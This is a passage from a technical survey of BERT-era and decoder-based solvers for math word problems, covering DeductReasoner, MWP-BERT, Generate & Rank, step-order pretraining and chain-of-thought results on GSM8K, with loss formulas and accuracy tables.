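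SVAMP is harder to solve from such hints. Patel and colleagues started with 100 problems from ASDiv-A that need one operation, and changed each in several ways. In one example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary. If the question is how many pens Jack has now, the equation is 8 − 3. If the question is about Mary, the equation becomes 5 + 3, and if Mary gives the pens to Jack, his total is 8 + 3. Other changes, such as reordering the sentences or adding an irrelevant number, leave the equation as it was.

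Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding which numbers belong in the equation. The training data are partly responsible, since the best solver reached about 65% when its training included other SVAMP problems. A low score on SVAMP therefore does not prove that an architecture cannot learn to choose the right numbers.

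Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (*Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, 2022) observe that BERT brought smaller gains on word problems than on tasks such as question answering. They suspect that the datasets are too small and repetitive. They also trained a BERT solver on MAWPS and gave it variations of a simple problem. It could work out how many apples Mary has if John has 5 and she has 2 more, but not who has fewer. That failure is hard to interpret, because a solver that writes equations cannot answer "John". Its failure on "What should be added to two to make it five?" is better evidence of a gap, since 5 − 2 would have been a suitable output.

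### Choosing pairs of quantities in DeductReasoner

An encoder can also produce an equation without a text decoder. DeductReasoner, by Jie and colleagues, replaces every number with the same symbol and uses BERT or RoBERTa to compute a vector for each number in context. It then repeatedly chooses two quantities and an operation.

For quantities with vectors $q_i$ and $q_j$ and an operation $op$, a small network with separate weights for each operation computes a vector for the result:

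$$e_{i,j,op}=\text{FFN}_{op}\left([\,q_i,\;q_j,\;q_i\circ q_j\,]\right)$$

Here $q_i\circ q_j$ is the product of the two vectors entry by entry. The system scores each candidate by adding a score for each quantity and one for the result:

$$s=s_q(q_i)+s_q(q_j)+s_e(e_{i,j,op})$$

Another term scores whether the calculation should stop after this step. The loss at each step is the highest score minus the score of the correct choice.

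Dana's problem has four quantities, which form ten pairs if a quantity can also pair with itself. Subtraction and division can take a pair in either order, so there are six possible operations and, excluding constants, 60 candidates for the first step. A correct first step is 10 + 3. The result becomes a fifth quantity, which the second step multiplies by 13. The third step subtracts 40, and the system stops.

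DeductReasoner adds each result to its list of quantities, so it can use a result more than once. One problem in its tests has the equation (8 × 3 + 3) × (8 × 3 + 3) ÷ 6 + 8. An ordinary tree decoder has to write 8 × 3 + 3 twice, while DeductReasoner can compute it once and multiply the result by itself. The drawback is that the number of candidates grows with every quantity and every step.

After each step, the system also updates the vectors of the other quantities. Without these updates, a pair that scored highly at the start would tend to keep its high score. Removing the updates lowered accuracy on Math23K from 85.1% to 77.8% but made almost no difference on MAWPS, where nearly all problems take one or two operations.

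Jie and colleagues used the same encoders as Lan and colleagues, so the results are a rough test of how much the output method matters. BERT scored 82.6% in DeductReasoner and 76.6% in BERTGen on Math23K (five-fold tests), 91.2% and 86.9% on MAWPS, and 35.3% and 24.8% on SVAMP. Changing the output method raised BERT's Math23K score by 6.0 points, well over twice BERTGen's lead over GPT-2. GPT-2 might also have scored higher with a different output method, so comparing complete solvers can't show which model understands the text better.

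Jie and colleagues used rules to supply some of their system's knowledge about numbers. For SVAMP, they excluded candidates that combined a quantity with itself or produced a negative result. These two rules raised the score from 35.3% to 42.3% with BERT and from 45.0% to 47.3% with RoBERTa.

Better encoders also helped. In later tests that allowed a quantity to pair with itself, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on SVAMP. DeBERTa, a newer masked encoder from Microsoft, scored 55.6% in its base version and 63.6% in its largest. MWP-BERT kept a BERT-style encoder but added training on quantities, while Generate & Rank taught a solver to rank its own equations.

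Irrelevant numbers still caused many errors. With RoBERTa, DeductReasoner solved 63.6% of the SVAMP problems whose equations use every number in the text, but only 27.0% of those with unused numbers. On Math23K, the figures were 87.1% and 62.1%. The cookie problem would belong to the harder group, because its equation uses only two of the four numbers.

The step-by-step scores can help locate an error. In one problem, an orchard has 255 apple trees, and planting another 35 pear trees would make the numbers of pear and apple trees equal. With 20 pear trees in a row, there are (255 − 35) ÷ 20 = 11 rows. DeductReasoner gave 255 + 35 a slightly higher probability than 255 − 35, so it predicted 14.5 rows. When Jie and colleagues rewrote the sentence to say that there were 35 fewer pear trees than apple trees, the system chose subtraction. The arithmetic had not changed, so the error must have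 come from how the system processed the original sentence.

### Predicting the branches of a tree together

DeductReasoner still makes its predictions one after another, while MWP-NAS, the solver of Bin and colleagues, predicts several parts of the equation at once. Its decoder is non-autoregressive, so symbols predicted in the same step do not depend on each other's final values.

The method uses a tree in which the order of the branches does not matter. Dana's money can be written as 13 × (10 + 3) − 40, as 13 × 10 + 13 × 3 − 40, or as Saturday's earnings minus the spending plus Sunday's earnings. To give all these equations one form, the software multiplies out the brackets and treats subtraction as the addition of a negative number. The top of the tree is then a plus sign with three branches: the product of 13 and 10, the product of 13 and 3, and −40. Each number can appear as itself,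 its negative, its reciprocal or its negative reciprocal. Two more operators handle negative products and reciprocals of sums.

MWP-NAS starts with BERT's or RoBERTa's vector for the whole problem. A Transformer with bidirectional attention predicts all the branches below the top of the solution tree, then the branches below each of those, until only numbers remain. Each operator has eight slots for its branches, and an end symbol marks how many are used. A small classifier chooses the form of each number.

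Filling several slots at once could cause the same problem as filling in two digits independently. If either slot could hold 13 or 10, the decoder might write 13 twice. Bin and colleagues reduce this risk by training with a fixed order, operators first and numbers last, which gives each slot a definite target. They also let slots attend to the slots under other operators, which makes the decoder less likely to repeat part of the calculation. Adding this attention raised accuracy on Math23K from 84.1% to 84.8%.

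On the same data split, DeductReasoner scored 84.3%. On the split Jie and colleagues used, MWP-NAS scored 86.1% and DeductReasoner 85.1%. On MAWPS, the two systems were less than a point apart. These differences are too small to establish that parallel prediction is better, but the scores show that an encoder-based solver does not need to write its equation from left to right. Parallel prediction suits equations better than prose because most equations are short and each level of the tree depends on a level that the decoder has already completed.

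The unified tree can also be used to check how often a right answer comes from a wrong equation. On Math23K, 84.3% of DeductReasoner's answers were right, but only 76.4% of its equations matched the reference exactly. When Bin and colleagues converted the equations to unified trees, 83.6% matched. Nearly all the mismatched equations that gave right answers were therefore equivalent ways of writing the same calculation, and few right answers were due to luck.

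### JiuZhang's two decoders

Some developers wanted a model that could classify problems and write explanations, since equations are a narrow kind of output. JiuZhang, named after a classical Chinese mathematics book, has separate components for the two tasks. In *JiuZhang*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained the model on about 1.28 million Chinese high-school problems with solutions.

The model has a shared encoder of ten layers and two small networks of two layers each. Zhao and colleagues call both small networks decoders, but one has bidirectional attention and works like the top of an encoder. Its output vectors are used for understanding tasks, such as identifying the topic of a problem. The other is an ordinary decoder that writes the text. Most of the computation for a problem takes place in the shared encoder, which runs once, so generating each new word requires running only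 the decoder's two layers.

The two networks learn from the same damaged text $\tilde{x}$ but have different losses. The understanding network has the same masked loss as BERT, and the generation network rewrites the whole text:

$$L_G=-\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\tilde{x})$$

Both losses change the shared encoder. Zhao and colleagues selected more tokens near the end of each text, where the solution approaches the answer. In later stages, the model also put shuffled sentences and formulas back in order, and each network corrected text the other had filled in.

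The shared encoder still classified problems well when it was also trained to generate text. CPT, the general Chinese model from which JiuZhang started, has the same two-part design. After further training on the mathematics texts with the two losses above, CPT identified problem topics with 72.0% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for BERT after masked training on the same texts and 73.3% for JiuZhang. CPT was already ahead of BERT before this training, so the comparison does not prove that the generation loss improved understanding, but there is no sign that it did harm.

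The results for written solutions were less consistent. When the models had to write an explanation and an answer for multiple-choice questions, JiuZhang answered 48.5% correctly, compared with 41.0% for a Transformer without pretraining. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the Transformer scored 46.0% and JiuZhang 44.0%. CPT scored 34.3% on these questions before its mathematical training and 41.8% after it. Having a pretrained encoder and its own decoder therefore did not give JiuZhang a reliable advantage in writing solutions.

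## Pretraining tasks that teach an encoder about quantities and solution steps

JiuZhang's developers trained it on mathematics texts before fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Other researchers gave BERT a similar intermediate stage of training but kept its architecture. Some continued ordinary masked training on mathematical text, while others added tasks such as detecting a misplaced solution step or predicting which operation connects two quantities. Keeping the architecture is practical because, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, changes to architecture or tokenization that greatly improve models trained from scratch often do little for models that have already completed pretraining.

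### Masked training on mathematics text

In *MathBERT*, Shen, Heffernan and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's masked training on about 100 million tokens of mathematics, including school curricula, textbooks and research paper abstracts. They then fine-tuned the model on three tasks from an online learning platform: identifying which of 213 skills a text involves, grading students' written answers, and judging whether an answer, such as −8.3 for 2.6 + (−10.9), is correct.

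MathBERT identified the skill with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the original BERT, and judged correctness with 94.1%, compared with 86.9%. Much of this gain did not depend on the large collection of mathematics texts. BERT reached 93.0% and 93.5% when the researchers continued its masked training only on the unlabelled texts of each task. Those texts included the test questions, which may have helped.

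By the end of training, MathBERT recovered more than 99.8% of the hidden tokens. Context alone rarely determines a word that reliably, so the model had probably memorised much of the text. None of the three tasks required it to solve a word problem.

### Detecting swapped solution steps

Piekos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2021), in *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning*, tested BERT on word problems from AQuA-RAT, in which each question has five answer options. The written explanations were available only during training.

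The researchers first continued BERT's masked training on the questions and explanations. Predicting a masked token in this text can amount to solving an equation, for example when the second number in 2 + 2 = 4 is masked.

They then added a task about the order of the steps. A program swaps two steps in some of the explanations, and the model has to tell whether a swap has taken place. In one version the program can swap any two steps, and in the other it swaps only neighbours. A small classifier uses BERT's vector for the whole input to compute the probability $p$ of a swap. With $y=1$ for a swapped explanation and $y=0$ for an intact one, the loss is

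$$L_{\text{order}}=-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Suppose an explanation of Dana's earnings has the steps 10 + 3 = 13, 13 × 13 = 169 and 169 − 40 = 129. If the last two change places, a model can detect the swap because the subtraction uses 169, which isn't calculated until the next step.

Some swaps, however, leave the explanation correct. If it calculates Saturday's earnings and Sunday's earnings separately, those two steps can come in either order, but the task still labels the exchange as a swap. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) instead reorders steps that don't depend on each other to create additional training solutions. Piekos and colleagues' models detected about 78% of swaps correctly when any two steps could change places and about 75% when only neighbours could. Some of the errors may have come from swaps that no reader could have detected.

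The table shows how accurately each version chooses the right option. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across random initialisations.

| Training between BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.3 ± 2.0 |
| Masked training on questions | 29.1 ± 1.7 |
| Masked training on questions and explanations | 32.3 ± 1.8 |
| The same, with any two steps swapped | 35.4 ± 1.0 |
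| The same, with neighbouring steps swapped | 37.0 ± 1.1 |

Before fine-tuning, Piekos and colleagues removed the explanations and the additional tasks. The final model picks one of five options for each question without writing the solution steps, so a correct choice does not show whether it carried out any of them.

The original BERT's score is also less impressive when compared with the 24.8% that always choosing the first option would have scored on this test set, rather than the 20% expected from random guessing. The best version scored 37.0%, close to the 36.4% and 37.9% scored by two systems designed more specifically for word problems.

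The test set has only about 250 questions, so the difference between the two step-order tasks is about four questions. Validation scores also correlated weakly with test scores, at only 0.08, though the correlation rose to 0.40 when the researchers added 5,000 training problems to the validation set. The overall gain of 8.7 points is more convincing than the ranking of the two tasks.

Explanations also give the model more text to learn from, so Piekos and colleagues compared models trained on about the same number of tokens. The model trained with explanations did better than the one trained with additional questions, but it had also trained on the step-order task, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the task. The last three versions in the table separate them better because they all used the same explanations. Their results suggest that the step-order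 task added 3 to 5 points.

Another task involving explanations did not help. The program replaced half of the explanations with ones from other problems and hid the numbers so the model could not detect the change by matching numbers. The best combination that included this task scored 33.9%.

### The test with reordered answer options

Piekos and colleagues gave the models each question five times to find out how many answers depended on the position of the options. For "How much is 27 / 3", they put the correct answer, 9, in each of the five positions in turn, alongside 13, 3, 12 and 17. A model scored a point only if it chose the correct answer all five times. Random guessing would score 0.032%.

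The original BERT succeeded on 4.3%, and the version trained on neighbouring steps succeeded on 11.0%. Most of both models' correct answers therefore depended on the order of the options.

BERT also tended to choose options that stood out, such as round numbers. In one problem that it solved, the options were 238, 289, 200, 287 and 187, and the correct answer was 200. The model trained on step order solved a problem where this tendency would not help: if 8 men finish a job in 6 days, how many men would finish it in half a day? The correct answer was 96, and the other options were 93, 94, 95 and 97.

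Piekos and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the influence of position. They trained on 25 random orders of the options, or had BERT encode the question $Q$ and each candidate answer $C$ separately. In the second method, a small network $f$ combines the two vectors and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct:

$$p(C\text{ is correct})=f\left([\,\text{BERT}(Q),\;\text{BERT}(C)\,]\right)$$

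In a third method, the question's vector also depends on all five options, but the position numbers restart at each option, so the model receives no information about their order. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in all five arrangements.

| Method | BERT | With the neighbouring-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Random orders during training | 13.4 | 19.7 |
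| Each option encoded separately | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| The same, with the other options visible | 16.1 | 23.9 |

The step-order task improved the score by 6 to 8 points with every method. A preference for certain positions cannot explain this gain, so it is better evidence of the task's value than ordinary accuracy is. Ordinary accuracy was slightly lower with separate encoding, at 33.5% and 35.4% for the last two methods.

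It is less clear whether the models benefited from learning the correct order itself. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that, on a set of difficult science questions, two large decoders extracted answers from written reasoning just as well after its lines were shuffled. Extracting an answer from finished reasoning is easier than solving a problem, so the result doesn't contradict Piekos and colleagues. But the task may have helped mainly by making the models use the content of the explanations.

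### MWP-BERT's tasks and losses

Placeholders such as n1 give an encoder no direct information about a number's size or type. *MWP-BERT* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the placeholders but trains the encoder to infer such properties from the surrounding words.

In one of their examples, workers have to produce 660 clothes. They have made 75 a day for 5 days and must finish in 3 more. The required daily output is (660 − 75 × 5) ÷ 3 = 95. If they had instead made 10% of the total each day, the equation would be 660 × (1 − 10% × 5) ÷ 3 = 110. The third number is n3 in both versions, so a solver has to use the context to determine whether it is a number of clothes or a share of the total.

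MWP-BERT combines masked language modelling with seven other tasks. Its masked language modelling hides 10% of the tokens, replaces another 10% with random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. In the losses below, $z_i$ is the encoder's vector for quantity $i$, and $\bar z$ is the average of all the token vectors. Each task has its own small network $f$, which Liang and colleagues discard before fine-tuning. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label.

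Two of the seven tasks need only the text of the problem:

- **Number counting** predicts how many numbers the problem contains. With $k$ as the correct count, the loss is $(f(\bar z)-k)^2$. The clothes problem has four numbers.
- **Number type** classifies each quantity as a whole number or not, with the loss $\sum_i \text{CE}(f(z_i),y_i)$. All four are whole numbers in the original problem. In the other version, n3 is not, because it stands for 10%.

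Three more need the value of the answer but not the equation:

- **Answer type** predicts whether the answer is a whole number, with the loss $\text{CE}(f(\bar z),y_a)$. For the clothes problem, it is.
- **Type comparison** predicts whether each quantity has the same type as the answer. The loss is $\sum_i \text{CE}(f(z_i),\,y_i\oplus y_a)$, where $\oplus$ gives 0 for matching types and 1 for different ones. The targets for the original problem are all 0. With 10%, the target for n3 becomes 1.
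- **Magnitude comparison** predicts whether each quantity is larger than the answer, with the loss $\sum_i \text{CE}(f(z_i),m_i)$. In the original problem, 660 is larger than 95, while 5, 75 and 3 are smaller.

The last two need the equation:

- **Operator prediction** takes the vectors of two quantities and predicts the operator between them, with the loss $\sum_{i,j}\text{CE}(f([z_i,z_j]),o_{ij})$. For 75 and 5, the target is multiplication.
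- **Tree distance** predicts how far apart two quantities are in depth in the equation tree, with the loss $\sum_{i,j}(f([z_i,z_j])-d_{ij})^2$.

The division sign is at the top of the clothes problem's tree. The number 3 is one level down, 660 is two levels down, and 75 and 5 are three levels down. The target distance is therefore 0 for 75 and 5, 1 for 660 and 75, and 2 for 75 and 3. This is a coarse description of the tree, because two numbers at the same depth have a distance of 0 even if they are in separate branches.

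The total loss is the sum of the masked loss and these seven terms. During pretraining, the encoder does not receive the values of the numbers, so it cannot calculate 95 and compare it with 75. It can learn only from the wording, for example that a total is usually larger than a daily amount. The magnitude task therefore teaches the model plausible relations between quantities, which is a narrower skill than knowing the size of a number.

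### MWP-BERT's results on probes and word problems

Liang and colleagues used probes to test BERT, RoBERTa and a version of each with the additional pretraining. The table shows the results for the two BERT models.

| Test | BERT | MWP-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Number counting (squared error) | 3.08 | 0.67 |
| Number type (accuracy) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Answer type (accuracy) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Type comparison (accuracy) | 0.77 | 0.87 |
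| Magnitude comparison (accuracy) | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Operator prediction (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Tree distance (squared error) | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose most in operator prediction, from 0.50 to 0.87. But these seven probes repeat the pretraining tasks, and MWP-BERT was trained on each of them with all its weights free to change, while BERT was not. The results confirm that the training worked, but they are weak evidence of a broader understanding of word problems.

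Quantity tagging is a more independent test, though it is still closely related to operator prediction. The model marks each number with a plus, a minus or, if the solution does not use it, "none", much like the arithmetic head used for DROP. In the cookie problem, 26 gets a plus, 9 gets a minus, and 17 and 14 get "none". BERT scored 84.5% and RoBERTa 84.6%, and additional pretraining raised both scores to about 91%. Liang and colleagues give 91.5% for MWP-BERT and 91.0% for MWP-RoBERTa in one table, but the reverse in another. An earlier system designed for tagging scored 90.8%, so the pretraining brought a general encoder up to the level of a specialised one.

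To solve word problems, Liang and colleagues combined each encoder with the tree decoder from GTS. They tested the solvers on Math23K and MathQA, an English dataset of about 37,000 problems taken from AQuA. They also trained the solvers on Math23K plus about 79,000 more Chinese problems. The figures are answer accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Math23K | Math23K, larger training set | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
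| BERT | 83.8 | 89.4 | 75.1 |
| MWP-BERT | 84.7 | 91.2 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa | 83.5 | 88.8 | 75.3 |
| MWP-RoBERTa | 84.5 | 90.2 | 76.6 |

Additional pretraining raised accuracy in every column, but by at most 1.8 points. On Math23K alone, MWP-BERT scored 0.9 points higher than BERT, a difference of nine of the 1,000 test problems. In five-fold tests, accuracy rose only from 82.0% to 82.4%.

Training the solver on more problems improved accuracy on Math23K far more than pretraining the encoder on tasks about the properties of quantities. MWP-BERT's pretraining used the 79,000 additional problems and their equations, and raised accuracy from 83.8% to 84.7%. Training the original BERT's solver to write the equations for those same problems raised it from 83.8% to 89.4%. Combining the two methods, by training MWP-BERT's solver on the larger set, raised it to 91.2%.

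The way Liang and colleagues divided their data may have inflated the Chinese results. The additional problems come from Ape210k, which has 210,488 problems and includes almost all of Math23K. Liang and colleagues selected 81,225 Ape210k problems, excluding duplicates of Math23K, and used the training portion for all the pretraining tasks. They used the other 129,263 problems for tasks that do not need an equation. The two groups add up to the whole collection, so the duplicates seem to have ended up in the second group. If so, MWP-BERT's pretraining included the text of Math23K's test problems and some information about their answers, though not their equations.

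### How much each task contributed

Liang and colleagues also pretrained BERT on smaller groups of tasks. They then trained each solver on the larger set and tested it on Math23K and on 1,837 problems from Ape210k.

| Pretraining tasks | Math23K | Ape210k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 80.4 |
| Masked language modelling only | 89.8 | 80.1 |
| All tasks that need only the text | 90.4 | 80.9 |
| Tasks that need the answer | 90.1 | 80.8 |
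| Tasks that need the equation | 91.0 | 80.5 |
| All tasks | 91.2 | 81.3 |

Pretraining on the two equation tasks alone scored within 0.2 points of the full set of tasks on Math23K. On Ape210k, it was barely better than no additional pretraining, and the text-only tasks did better. Masked training on word problems had little effect on either test.

Leaving one task out of a group gave scores between 89.6% and 90.6% on Math23K and between 80.2% and 80.6% on Ape210k. A solver with about 90% accuracy has a standard error of roughly one point on 1,000 problems. Liang and colleagues do not show how much the scores vary between training runs, so we can't tell from these small differences which tasks matter most.

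The pretraining may have helped with harder problems, as measured by the length of the equation. Accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.3% on problems with three operators and from 58.0% to 67.7% on those with four, but each gain amounts to about three problems. Both models scored 90.7% on the 485 problems with two operators, the largest group.

### Contrastive training on equation patterns

The gains may be small partly because an encoder already learns about operators when it trains as part of a solver. In *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this in a solver that combined BERT with the same tree decoder. During training, BERT's vectors for problems with the same equation template moved closer together. Problems with similar wording had similar vectors in the lower layers, but similarity increasingly followed the template in the upper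 layers, even when the problems were about different things. The solver was also more likely to fail on problems whose vectors were far from the average for their template.

Li and colleagues strengthened this tendency with contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related examples together and those of unrelated examples apart. In one problem, Larry has n1 cards and a hippopotamus eats n2 of them, so the equation is n1 − n2. In another, Frank earns n1 dollars, spends n2 and buys games that cost n3 each, so the equation is (n1 − n2) ÷ n3. The two problems form a positive pair because the first equation's tree matches part of the second's. A negative example has a tree with the same number of nodes but different operators.

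Let $e$ be the decoder's vector for a problem's equation tree, $e^+$ its vector for the matching tree or part of a tree, and $e^-$ its vector for the negative example. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}}=\sum\max\left(0,\;0.2+\text{sim}(e,e^-)-\text{sim}(e,e^+)\right)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The loss is zero once the positive example is more similar than the negative one by at least 0.2. If their similarities are 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the loss is 0.1. Li and colleagues add five times this loss to the ordinary loss for writing the equation. The task is therefore part of training the solver, not a separate pretraining stage.

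Contrastive training raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.2% on Math23K and from 75.1% to 76.3% on MathQA. These gains are similar in size to MWP-BERT's and smaller than the difference between the two studies' baselines. BERT with this kind of decoder scored 82.4% on Math23K in Li and colleagues' tests and 83.8% in Liang and colleagues' tests.

With a multilingual BERT, the gain on Math23K was larger, from 80.5% to 83.9%. Each Chinese problem in this experiment had a positive example in English, so the model could not match the two by their wording. Most of the gain made up for the multilingual solver's lower starting point, but the result suggests that an equation pattern learned in one language can help in another.

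Learning equation patterns did not make Li and colleagues' solver reliable on unfamiliar variations. In later tests by Huang and colleagues, it scored 87.2% on MAWPS but only 32.4% on SVAMP. Graph2Tree, which has no pretrained encoder, did about as well on SVAMP, scoring 31.9%.

### Generate & Rank

In *Generate & Rank*, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a solver to recognise wrong equations as well as write correct ones. They started with BART, an encoder-decoder whose encoder and decoder were both pretrained. The official BART was available only in English, so they used a multilingual version, mBART.

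The model first writes ten candidate equations. It then processes each candidate together with the problem, and a classifier estimates from the vector at the end of the equation whether it is correct. The generator and the ranker share the same weights, and their losses are added together:

$$L=L_{\text{generate}}+L_{\text{rank}}$$

The ranking loss is a two-class cross-entropy, like the one Piekos and colleagues used for swapped steps. Its training examples include the model's own candidates and altered versions of the correct equation. For the cookie problem, a program could change 26 − 9 to 26 + 9, reverse it to 9 − 26, extend it to 26 − (9 + 14) or reduce it to 26. It then calculates each result and labels the equation correct if the value matches the answer. Reversing an addition therefore does not count as an error, whereas the step-order task labels even a harmless exchange as a swap.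 However, an equation can give the right value by coincidence, as 17 on its own would in the cookie problem.

Generate & Rank scored 85.4% on Math23K's test set and 84.3% in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 84.7% and 82.4% for MWP-BERT. The pretrained decoder does not explain this lead, since mBART without ranking scored only 80.8% on the test set, lower than the original BERT with a tree decoder. Most of the improvement over mBART came from the ranking task. Training with both the generation and ranking losses raised the generator's own score to 83.4%, and using the ranker to choose among its candidates added another two points.

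Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of wrong equations. It fell to 75.2% when the ranking examples were random equations from the training set. Using new candidates and alterations in each training round gave 85.4%, compared with 83.1% when the examples stayed the same.

Ranking helped most with longer equations. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.8% on problems with one operation, but from 71.2% to 79.1% on those with three and from 53.0% to 63.6% on those with four. The method is not specific to BART, so a solver based on MWP-BERT might also have improved by learning to rank its equations.

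### Comparable objectives from 2025 and 2026

Some later methods train encoders to recognise equivalent expressions. *E-Gen* (2025) uses a contrastive loss to move the vectors of equivalent expressions closer together and away from those of other expressions. *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions* (2026) applies a similar method to differential equations with a BERT-style encoder. A program creates the equivalent versions by swapping the two sides of additions and multiplications, so no human labels are needed. These methods group expressions that have the same meaning but different structures, unlike the method of Li and colleagues, which grouped different problems by the structure of their equations.

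*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* found that imprecise values in decoders' number vectors, as measured by a probe, accounted for a large part of their errors in simple arithmetic. Adjusting the vectors to fit the pattern the probe had identified reduced these errors. Those decoders do their own calculations, so precise values are more useful to them than to MWP-BERT's solver.

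Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, adapted BERT's idea of restoring damaged text to two small decoders. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. Wang and colleagues added an earlier stage that rewards it for filling in hidden formulas or putting shuffled solution steps back in order. For a solution with $n$ steps, the ordering reward is

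$$r_{\text{order}}=1-\frac{\text{number of steps in the wrong position}}{n}$$

If the model swaps the last two of three steps, the reward is 1/3. If it moves the first step to the end, every step is in the wrong position and the reward is 0, even though the other two are still in the right order. Like the original step-order task, this reward penalises other orders that are equally valid.

For hidden formulas, the reward is the average match between the model's completions and the original formulas. Wang and colleagues also describe ClozeMath, a related method from 2025 that hides equations during fine-tuning but does not use the result as a reward.

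With the additional stage, Qwen2.5-3B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.9% on MATH-500 and from 36.1% to 40.8% on problems from a 2023 American competition. The other model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, improved by less than a percentage point on both tests. Across all four tests and both models, the average gain was about 1.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 9.9%, which depends heavily on tests with very low scores. On one, an increase from 2.03% to 2.76% counts as a 36% gain.

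The first stage used 20,000 examples, and the comparison models apparently had no equivalent stage, so some of the improvement may be due to the additional training. Still, the models trained this way write complete solutions from left to right, while Piekos and colleagues' encoder only selected an option. The experiment shows that step-order and fill-in tasks do not require an encoder, and that a model trained on them can still generate text in the usual way.

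## Why writing out the steps put decoders ahead on word problems

Most BERT-based solvers produced only an equation and left the arithmetic to a program. From 2021, researchers got large decoders to write complete solutions in words, writing down each intermediate result before starting the next step. GSM8K became a standard test of this approach because its problems come with solutions in ordinary sentences.

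### Fine-tuned GPT-3 and the verifier

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 decoder, with 3 to 175 billion parameters. The 6-billion-parameter version solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out the steps, but only 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly. Some of this gap may be due to a calculator program, which filled in the result during testing whenever the model wrote a calculation in a marked format. The program could not help when the model wrote no steps.

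An early mistake can also carry through the rest of a written solution. In one problem, Cindy's books include a French book that weighs 4 pounds, an English book that weighs 3 pounds, and a history book that weighs twice as much as the English one. The largest GPT-3 correctly added 4 and 3, but then doubled the 7 instead of the 3, and gave the total weight of all her books as 25 pounds instead of 17. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a decoder has no mechanism for correcting such an error after writing it.

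Cobbe and colleagues added a verifier, a second GPT-3 model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned model, labelled each one by its final answer, and trained the verifier on the labels. At test time, the first model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks one. Generate & Rank used the same idea for equations, but with one network to both write and judge them. With 6 billion parameters in each network, Cobbe and colleagues' system slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The verifier was also a decoder, although judging a finished solution is the kind of comprehension task that textbooks assign to encoders.

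Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues matched the best of these results without fine-tuning. They placed eight example problems before each test problem. Each example gave only the answer in the ordinary version, while the other version also included a chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved without a calculator.

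| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Cobbe and colleagues' best score was 55%. LaMDA and PaLM are Google decoders, and Codex is an OpenAI model trained on program code.

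Every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse when it wrote steps, because the steps were often fluent but illogical. Causal attention was therefore not enough for a model to benefit from writing steps. UL2, the 20-billion-parameter encoder-decoder, improved only from 4.1% to 4.4%.

Size also explains part of the decoders' lead over BERT. The largest PaLM has nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as GenBERT's encoder. Even without written steps, it scored 69.4% on SVAMP, above the 63.6% that DeductReasoner reached with its largest encoder. Writing out the steps raised PaLM's score to 79.0%. On AQuA, PaLM scored 35.8% with steps, while Piekos and colleagues' BERT scored 37.0% without them. However, their BERT was trained on that dataset, and the difference is about three questions.

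To find out why the steps help, Wei and colleagues tested three alternatives on the largest LaMDA. On GSM8K, it scored 6.5% with answers alone and 14.3% with steps. It scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before the answer, 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. Extra tokens without content did not help, nor did steps written too late to affect the answer. Equations did help on SVAMP's shorter problems, raising the score from 29.5% to 35.1%, close to the 36.7% with full steps.

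One of LaMDA's errors shows the difficulty of going straight to an equation. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, and gave 6 as the answer. With written steps, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then the correct total of 9. The wrong equation also equals 9, so a system that wrote it and had a program evaluate it would have been marked correct by coincidence.

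A model that wrote out its steps still had to understand the problem. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found major errors of understanding or coherence in 54% of them. The rest were almost correct, with a calculation error or a missing step.

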